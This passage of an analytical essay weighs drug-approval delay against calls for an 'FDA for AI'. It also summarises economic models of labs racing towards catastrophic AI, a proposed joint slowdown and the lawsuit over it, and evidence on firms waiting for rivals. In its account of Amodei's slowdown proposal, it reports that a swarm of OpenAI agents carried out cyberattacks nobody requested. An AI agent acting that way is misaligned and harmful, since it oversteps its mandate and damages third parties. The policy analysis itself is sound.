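The usual 2.5 percent limit on the chance of approving a useless drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and too lax for five. The best limit depends heavily on how likely new drugs are to work. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60 percent chance of working rather than 50, the best limit would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If most such drugs failed, the limit would have to be stricter.

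### Do regulators delay because they fear blame?

Critics of the FDA say it is cautious because it fears blame, since the victims of delay are hard to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places these victims in "an invisible graveyard". Wardell and Lasagna made the same complaint about sleeping pills. Hardly anyone noticed the deaths caused by the lack of a new drug, they argued, but a new drug that killed as many people would have been a national disaster. Officials can also win praise for refusing a drug. Kelsey was present when President Kennedy signed the 1962 amendments.

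The results on thresholds only partly fit this explanation. A regulator that feared blame above all would be especially strict with drugs for milder diseases, where side effects cause outrage and patients lose little by waiting. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found the usual threshold too lax for those diseases. They trace that threshold to quality control in manufacturing, which suggests that regulators use it out of habit rather than fear. Still, a regulator can be cautious in ways other than setting a strict statistical threshold, such as asking for more trials or taking longer to review them.

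Regulators also face pressure to hurry. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental drugs. The agency later came to rely on industry fees. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large AI companies, says this reliance can make a regulator beholden to the firms it reviews. Fear of blame is a plausible reason for delay, but its strength depends on how organised the patients are and who pays the reviewers.

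### The dispute over "an FDA for AI"

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an agency like the FDA to review AI systems before large-scale deployment. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. A firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about requiring AI models to be approved before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said it was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced ("frontier") models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A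 month later the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, applies the history of drug approval to AI. It opens with the delayed approval of beta blockers, to which experts attribute thousands of deaths a year, and argues that fear of blame would lead officials to hold back AI models too. It says delay could do more harm with AI than with drugs, since a general-purpose model may help with diagnosis, cybersecurity and research at once. The essay adds that large companies can afford lawyers and delays while start-ups cannot, and that requiring approval for systems that generate speech might violate the First Amendment. It recommends voluntary testing, with the government sharing information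 and responding to concrete threats.

Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. It dates the approval of propranolol for angina to 1978, but Wardell and Lasagna, writing in 1975, put it in 1973. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model may stay current. The figure for drugs includes discovery, laboratory work and trials, much of which a careful company would do anyway. Carpenter and Ezell agree that approval is expensive mainly because of the experiments it requires, not the agency's decision. The relevant delay for AI is therefore the time a developer spends on tests it would not otherwise run, plus the time the regulator takes to review them.

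Supporters of approval reply that some of those tests are useful beyond the approval decision. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's rules made drug companies invest in research and documentation, and that the industry had previously been about as opaque as AI is now. The resulting evidence helped doctors, insurers and other researchers as well as the agency. Requiring every company to produce such evidence before launch also means that none can avoid the expense by waiting for its rivals.

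However, requiring approval does not guarantee good evidence, as the scarcity of prospective trials for FDA-authorised AI devices shows. The benefit that the AI Now Institute describes depends on what the regulator asks for, and a regulator could ask for evidence without the power to block a release. It would have less leverage, though, because companies have the strongest reason to comply when they need permission to sell.

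### Which AI systems resemble drugs

The harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, although thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it. Software that misreads an X-ray also harms the patient whose scan it reads. Other AI systems affect people who never chose to use them, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software or the targets of a cyberattack.

Suppose a useless drug did ten times as much harm per patient as assumed. For a pancreatic cancer trial of the size in the table, the threshold formula's optimal probability of approving it would fall from 28 percent to about 8 percent. If the drug did a hundred times as much harm, which is possible only if people who never took it suffer too, the probability would be about 1.3 percent. In that case, the regulator should be stricter than the FDA is now, even for a deadly disease.

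Companies can also withdraw a drug, but Vioxx stayed on the market for five years, and withdrawing it did not undo the harm it had caused. A developer can withdraw a model much faster if it runs on the developer's own servers, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Switching off a model does not undo an attack that someone has carried out with it.

Drug trials limit harm by starting with few people, and researchers know most of what to look for, such as liver damage. X-ray software is even easier to test safely, because a hospital can run it on old scans with known diagnoses. Tests of a general-purpose model have to cover far more possible harms, some of which nobody may have thought of. Rare harms are hard to detect even in medicine. If none of 1,000 trial participants suffers a particular injury, it may still affect 3 in every 1,000 users. A catastrophe that happens only once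 would leave no earlier cases to count, and keeping the trial small might not limit the damage.

Benefits raise a similar problem. Researchers can measure whether a cancer drug lengthens lives in a trial and how many tumours X-ray software finds. But the AI Now Institute notes that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims specific enough to test. This makes it hard for a regulator to confirm the benefits before release, and for critics of delay to show how large the forgone benefits are. The essay against an FDA for AI and the AI Now Institute nevertheless agree that any review should count benefits as well as harms.

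Finally, the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease or use, called an indication, while a general-purpose model has no single use to approve. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* narrows this difference by pointing out that doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose, and that they began giving dexamethasone to Covid patients within hours of a favourable trial result. But doctors have professional training and a duty to the patient, whereas a chatbot's users often decide for themselves what to ask and whether to trust the answer. Developers also keep changing their models, while a drug stays the same after approval.

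Diagnostic software with a defined task closely resembles a drug, and in some ways is easier to test and withdraw. The same lessons from slow drug approval apply: delay can lead to deaths, the required evidence should depend on how badly patients need the product, and early release works better with close monitoring. Patients may also turn to something worse while they wait. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that people make heavy use of potentially unsafe and ineffective treatments before the FDA approves an alternative. Similarly, someone without access to approved diagnostic software could ask a general chatbot.

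AI that proposes new drugs needs less scrutiny of its ordinary mistakes, because the drugs still have to go through trials. If the AI works well, the FDA could become the bottleneck. *AI and the FDA* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's prediction that the agency's backlog will reach a record high later this decade.

Software for hiring, lending or policing fits the comparison with drugs less well. Researchers can test it on a defined task, but the organisation that buys it gets much of the benefit while other people bear the consequences of many of its errors. A general chatbot resembles a drug only when it performs a specific task, such as answering questions about symptoms, and a regulator could review that use without approving the whole model. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that FDA-style review suits particular applications better than underlying models.

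The comparison is weakest for frontier models that might help someone cause a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation in its simple form suits these models, because the product is hard to define, the probabilities of harm are unknown and the harm may spread from place to place. The same features make the drug lag a poor guide to how much harm caution does. Peltzman, Wardell and Philipson all studied products whose harm was limited mainly by how many people took them, and none of their estimates includes a small chance of a disaster many times worse than the harm from Vioxx.

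## The argument that competition still brings AI out too early

Those who think competition brings AI out too early worry most about the kind of disaster that the drug studies left out. The firm that builds a powerful system first takes customers and income from its rivals. If the system causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, including the firms that held back. So each firm has more reason to hurry than to slow down, even if all would prefer a slower pace.

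Some heads of AI companies describe their own position this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

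### Why gradual adoption can be best

Judging whether adoption is too fast requires an idea of the right speed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case every sector using it suffers damage and some cannot switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

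Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and assume a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40, to about 3 percent.

A sector should switch to AI once the extra output from a year's use exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times what it would then lose. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

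In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. A disaster does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. Firms bear only the square root of the damage, so a firm in the most dangerous sector counts damage of 2.2 times output instead of 5. The equations give the following shares of sectors using the new technology.

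| Years without a disaster | Best share, 2.6% growth | Firms' choice, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth | Firms' choice, 3.8% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with capability, so the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it does more harm if it goes wrong. A short delay also forgoes a smaller share of the benefit when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

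Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media platform could profit from spreading disinformation even if the effect on democracy were disastrous, and it would then be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax on AI cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI for a period while leaving the others free to choose.

The finding that firms move too fast depends on the model's assumption that they keep the whole value of what they produce as profit. Because they bear only part of the damage, they can then err only towards haste. If they instead kept a fifth of that value with either technology, as in the earlier example where consumer surplus was four times profit, they would weigh √d of the damage d against a fifth of the output. This is equivalent to weighing 5√d against all of it. Since 5√d is larger than d for any damage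 below 25 times output, firms would adopt too slowly in every sector.

A second assumption favours delay. In this model, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so early use adds nothing to what it learns. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Such experiments would suit X-ray software, whose mistakes come to light through use, better than a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it failed.

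### Why a firm might race towards a loss

Firms in the model of Choi and colleagues sometimes race even though a firm that waits loses nothing if its rival's system proves unsafe. Racing becomes much more attractive when waiting does not protect a firm from the harm a rival's unsafe system causes.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

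Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago article that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that if either of two firms races, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 6. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 1. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.8. A firm that drops out while its rival races expects −1.2, because it still faces the catastrophe but can't win the prize. If neither races, both get zero. Racing alone brings −0.4, so each firm would stay out if it expected the other to stay out, but would race if it expected the other to race.

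The X-ray companies differ because one company's faulty launch does not harm the other. So whether rivals wait for each other or race depends partly on whether the harm stays with the firm that caused it and its customers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can let firms work on safety as well as speed. They therefore do not conclude that cutting the industry's resources would make it safer. The University of Chicago article also mentions a government project that put safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

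The effect of extra competitors is less clear if they bring their own money and computers instead of dividing a fixed supply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines this case. If each new lab adds its own danger to the total, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

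Gan mainly studies how much faster labs develop AI when they compete, and why. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. When they race, they put 50 percent into capability, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

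Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same capability share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the share falls to 0.06 percent, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

Delay has two opposite effects on risk here. Safety research continues while capability research slows, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. But the labs also spend longer running dangerous models at each stage. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the net effect is to cut the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by at least

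Nr + (N − 1)wv.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures the cost of getting paid later. The strength of the contest, w, is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and v is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, w = 7.5 percent and v = ½, a racing lab requires a cut of about 8.3 percent for each month of delay, while 0.25 percent is enough under the common rule.

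Two forces make up the difference. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. Gan removes each force separately to see what happens. (The 37 months in the table follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| | Cut in hazard demanded for a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
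| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete but count all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but labs count a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting the whole hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better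 chance at the prize.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability, then chose the contest strength that would make them do so. The 18 months are therefore not a forecast of what competition will do. The model does show that, if the danger is this large, discounting and the shared hazard alone cannot explain such speed.

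If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The share of the gap due to the contest falls to 44 percent on average, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan reports that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates cover every possible future, and the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

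The case for a slow common rule also depends on the labs learning from safety research during the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and they would not slow down at all, whether they followed the common rule or raced. The model also compares extremes, but a common rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would still cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

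One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it slowed to 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut their capability share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. Publishing every research finding immediately would do far more, because no lab could get ahead, and each would bear in full the danger its research added to. Gan adds that in practice releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

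### When rivals can restrain each other

Rival firms can avoid racing even without a law. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, each watching the other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays level with safety knowledge. Once it gets ahead, a disaster can occur at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

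The result depends on how a disaster rate compares with what the firms gain from speed. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and b the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The danger rises as the firms' capabilities get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make racing equally profitable.

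- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing can last, and racing under all circumstances cannot.

When both firms race, they move ahead of safety at speed 1 − g. Each firm's profit grows by a − b for each unit of progress, because the rival's gains offset part of its own. If the hazard is lower than this extra growth, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. Competition then causes no distortion when judged by the joint-profit benchmark, but the public may still face more danger than it would choose.

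Rivalry can hurt the firms themselves when the effective hazard is in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = ½, that range runs from 0.5 to 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm would get 0.400 if both paced but gets 0.345 when both race. Yet a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens would only lose its lead by slowing down. Above the range, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival is reckless.

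So the firms restrain themselves more readily when the danger is greater. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model assumes that both firms know how large the hazard is, and firms that think it is small will race. It also assumes that a disaster would end their profits. A disaster that killed many people but left the firms in business would give them less reason to hold back. And firms that begin far ahead of safety may keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

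Restraint is even harder when models stay hidden until deployment, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. The longer the lag before deployment, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival finds out. In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if this lag is short enough. Outsiders can therefore mistake a long period of private work before release for caution when the firms are actually racing.

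*Racing to Ruin* describes another kind of waiting, roughly the reverse of free-riding on rivals' trials. Each firm can permanently stop developing AI, but would rather do so after confirming that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes long enough, both may continue until disaster occurs. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop.

### Speed of development, date of release and the users' interest

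Most of these models concern how fast firms develop AI, not when they release it. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest to deployment, since they ask when each sector should start using a technology. *Racing to Ruin* attributes all the danger to developing the technology and none to using what already exists. Racing does tend to bring AI out early, because a lab must normally sell its models to profit from a lead and racing leaves less time for safety work. But a firm could race to build a dangerous model and still be too slow to release a useful medical product that it finished a year ago, so evidence of a development race doesn't show that firms release every product too soon.

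Even a pace slower than racing may not be best for society. Gan says the common rule is not a social optimum because it leaves out consumer surplus and the losses a catastrophe would inflict on people outside the labs.

Adding consumer surplus need not change how long it is best to wait. Suppose society would gain five times as much from the finished technology as the labs would, that delay postpones all of these gains equally, and that a catastrophe would destroy them all. The gains and losses from waiting would both be five times as large, so 69 months would still be best. That wait is too long if delay deprives users of a larger share of their gains than it does the labs, as it would for patients who die before a cure arrives. If a catastrophe would also destroy what people already have without AI, such as their lives, the wait is too short.

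Under Gan's equations, the racing period of 18 months would be best for society only if each month of delay destroyed 8.3 percent of everything at stake, or more than 60 percent in a year. If each month destroyed 0.75 percent, the best period would be 55 months. With the lower, 25 percent chance of catastrophe, racing would be justified at a loss of 1.7 percent a month, or about 18 percent a year. Someone can therefore reject the 69-month rule as too slow for users and still think the labs are going too fast.

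Slower development would also leave more computing power for users. With only 0.06 percent going to capability, almost 95 percent would be available to serve customers, compared with 45 percent in the race. Users would get more use out of current models but wait longer for better ones. Gan does not claim that they would gain overall, because the analysis does not include prices or demand.

### The charge that a joint slowdown would harm users

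If no firm can safely slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei proposed to do this in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

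Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not call for a halt and expected progress still to seem fast. He argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about serious misbehaviour, but that researchers can learn this from current models. He had become more worried since the summer, as AI began to speed up its own development and after a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

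Others had asked for something similar in a letter of 4 September, posted on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They called on all leading labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing that third parties could verify, and said the framework should not replace government action.

A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither wait would stop a company from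 selling a finished model in the meantime, but customers would get the next model later.

Opponents see these proposals as a threat to users. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law to allow talks about safety.

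The economic worry behind the suit is sound, whatever a court makes of the evidence. Firms that choose their timing together to maximise joint profit still ignore consumer surplus, so they may withhold a system that would benefit the public, as in the earlier example with a liability of 30. Labs also spend heavily to keep up with each other, so an agreement to slow down and spend less would raise their profits even if it prevented no disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this motive because its firms have no development costs.

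Amodei's plan differs from a secret cartel because he asks for outside evaluators and legislation. Gan likewise distinguishes limits on research and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but warns that the model does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless. To defend a joint slowdown, the companies would need to show that they used the time for safety work and that the limits were no tighter than this work required. Outside evaluators could check how the companies used the time more easily than whether the limits were too tight.

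David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Audits and risk assessments could serve large companies, which can afford them more easily than new ones can. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone could also help the leading company by preserving its lead. But if the wait applied only to the most capable models, it would delay the leader first and give others time to catch up.

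The companies' interest in common rules does not make their warnings false. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that because the race is dangerous, firms can gain from limits on all of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially while Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A public regulator could meet that objection and still slow the race.

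The agreement that companies have signed does not limit speed. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee, but the accord sets no penalties.

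Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab would still gain as much from speed. Users therefore have little reason to fear delay from the accord as signed. The accord could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the labs would respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

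The subscribers complain that AI companies compete too little. If they are right, competition was protecting users from excessive caution, and the remedy is to keep the companies from coordinating. The free-riding argument implies that coordination could help, since companies that wait for each other to launch first would serve users sooner if they could agree on who should go first.

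## Whether developers and their customers really wait for others

An agreement on who should launch first would help users only if companies are waiting for each other. A late launch does not prove that they are, because a company may also delay when its own tests find a fault or its lawyers are nervous. A company that is free-riding on rivals' trials should wait longer when more rivals have similar products close to launch, since it can expect to learn more by waiting. Once one of those rivals launches and the results come in, the company should soon launch its own product or give it up. A company that shelves a product after its own failed test would have done the same without any rivals.

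### Oil wells and neighbouring leases

The most detailed evidence of companies waiting for each other comes from oil exploration. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979 off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. Each lease gave a company five years to start exploring a tract of seabed. If it didn't, the tract went back to the government. An exploratory well took about three months and cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored tracts proved worth developing. Neighbouring tracts often share the same geology, so a company could learn a lot from a well on the next tract.

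Hendricks and Porter calculated how long two neighbours would wait if each acted for itself. A typical drilled tract earned about $3.65 million after costs, so at an interest rate of 1 percent a quarter, a three-month delay cost about $36,500. If the neighbour drilled in the meantime, the chance of avoiding a dry well was worth about $750,000. Waiting therefore paid whenever the neighbour had more than about a 5 percent chance of drilling that quarter. In equilibrium each company drills with that probability every quarter, and there is a 15 percent chance that neither drills until the last quarter of the lease. A single owner of both tracts would drill one and, three months later, decide whether to drill the other.

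The real companies behaved much like this. After a short setup period, the share of remaining tracts they started drilling each quarter fell until the end of the third year. It then rose slowly and jumped as the leases were about to expire. Oil prices hardly moved for most of the period, so the companies were not waiting for a better price. They never drilled 24.3 percent of the tracts, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each of those leases.

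The evidence on the number of neighbours is weaker. Where the government had sold more than ten tracts in an area at once, companies were usually still starting wells in the fifth year. In about 65 percent of the smaller areas they had finished before then, perhaps because a few neighbours can coordinate. But the areas where they finished early had only about three tracts each, so there was less to drill. Companies also drilled more after their neighbours had drilled, but successful wells nearby encouraged them less than Hendricks and Porter expected. The tracts left to the final year were poorer than the rest, so some of the delay cost very little.

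These companies could wait because nobody else could take their tracts before the leases ran out, but an AI developer has no such protection.

### Drugs and medical devices

Drug companies are a closer match, since a company that waits uses up patent time and may lose patients to a rival. They seem to race more than they wait. A Tufts University study examined 40 classes of drugs that work in similar ways, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. In classes whose first drug was approved between 2005 and 2011, 90 percent of the later drugs had already entered human trials when the first was approved, and 57 percent had reached Phase III, the last stage before a company applies to sell a drug. Joseph DiMasi of Tufts called the process a "highly risky competitive race", according to Applied Clinical Trials (2015). *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*, which covers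 43 classes, found that the second drug was typically approved 2.7 years after the first.

These figures show that few companies waited for a rival's drug to be on sale before testing their own. Companies could still have waited at an earlier stage, for the results of a rival's trials. The figures also cover only drugs that eventually reached the market, so they leave out companies that gave up while waiting.

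Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied what companies do when a rival's drug trial fails. He followed 10,639 projects in Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. If the failed drug treated the same disease and acted on the same biological target, other companies dropped their own projects at a rate 109 percent higher than usual over the next two quarters, or roughly 2.5 percent a quarter instead of 1.2 percent. A failure with the same target but a different disease raised the rate by 17 percent. When the drugs shared only the disease, a failure had no effect on average, even though it removed a competitor.

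In 2018, for example, a cancer drug from Incyte failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug, and Bristol-Myers pulled out of three trials. Both companies learned from Incyte's failure, but neither had waited for the result before starting its own trials.

Krieger thinks drug companies have very little reason to wait and see, because trials take so long and patents expire so soon. His method assumes that companies don't wait, so his results cannot prove it. He did check whether companies that entered Phase II after a rival reacted more strongly to the rival's failure than companies that entered before it. The reactions were similar, and if anything stronger among the companies that entered first.

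Krieger also found that having similar rivals can make a company bolder. Projects with more than the median number of rivals using the same technology were 24 percent more likely to end at any given point in Phase II. His explanation is that companies are willing to start riskier projects when they expect news from rivals, because a rival's failure lets them stop early and save the rest of the money. In this case, learning from rivals leads companies to start trials sooner.

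A change in disclosure rules offers a more direct test of whether companies wait for others. In 2017 the FDA began requiring companies to publish the results of many more trials on time. The share of Phase II trials with results published within two years rose from 68 to 78 percent, and for unsuccessful trials it rose from 60 to 75 percent. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that companies then slowed down. The median Phase II trial lengthened from about 700 to about 900 days, and the share of Phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to less than half.

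Cunningham and colleagues found that after the rule took effect, but not before, companies were less likely to start a Phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. Rising costs or new ways of running trials could also explain a slowdown after 2017, but they would not explain this pattern. The companies seem to have been waiting for results they now expected to see.

The companies may have been waiting for two kinds of news. A company became more likely to start a trial when drugs that worked in the same way as its own succeeded, and less likely when they failed. The effects were reversed for competing drugs in the same therapeutic class, where a one-standard-deviation increase in failures raised the chance of a new trial by 1.86 percentage points. So a company can gain from waiting either because it learns about its own product or because its rival may drop out,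 as in the two-firm model of Choi and colleagues.

Krieger's data end before the new rule, so the two studies do not conflict. Together they suggest that drug companies mostly race, but wait more when they can count on seeing their rivals' results soon. AI developers can see much of what happens after a rival's public launch within days, which should encourage them to wait. But if a model stays current for only 10 to 15 months, an extra 200 days of waiting would use up roughly half of that time, so the delay would hurt an AI developer more than a drug company.

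Medical device companies have a different reason to let a rival go first, which is a shorter FDA review. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, examined three decades of approvals of high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and coronary stents. The first device of its kind spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer under review than the next one. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of this delay at 7 percent or more of the total cost of bringing a device to market. The first drug in a class doesn't face this delay. In a study Stern cites, the second drug took about a week longer than the first.

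Unfamiliar technology does not seem to be the cause of the slow reviews. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. Design changes put later models in a new FDA category, and the first model in that category was slow to get through review even though the agency knew the technology well. Reviews became faster once the FDA published clear guidelines.

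A company could therefore save months by letting a rival find out what the FDA wants to see. Small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of device, which fits this explanation, although they may lack the money. But Stern measured the FDA's review times, not how long companies held devices back. And the second company gains an easier application, not evidence that its device is safe. Clear guidelines would remove that advantage without any agreement among rivals.

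### The timing of AI releases

Google is the best-known case of an AI company that seemed to wait. It presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but its only public chatbot was still a small test app when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later and opened it to users in March 2023.

Free-riding and racing could both produce a long delay that ends soon after a rival moves. Google may have launched a chatbot because ChatGPT had shown that a launch was less risky than Google had feared, or because it was afraid of losing its search users. ChatGPT was by then notorious for making things up, so its launch can hardly have persuaded Google that chatbots were reliable. But it did show that people would use an unreliable one, which was useful information for a company with a reputation for accurate answers. Google also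 had a profitable search business to protect, which would have been a reason to hesitate even if no other company had been working on chatbots.

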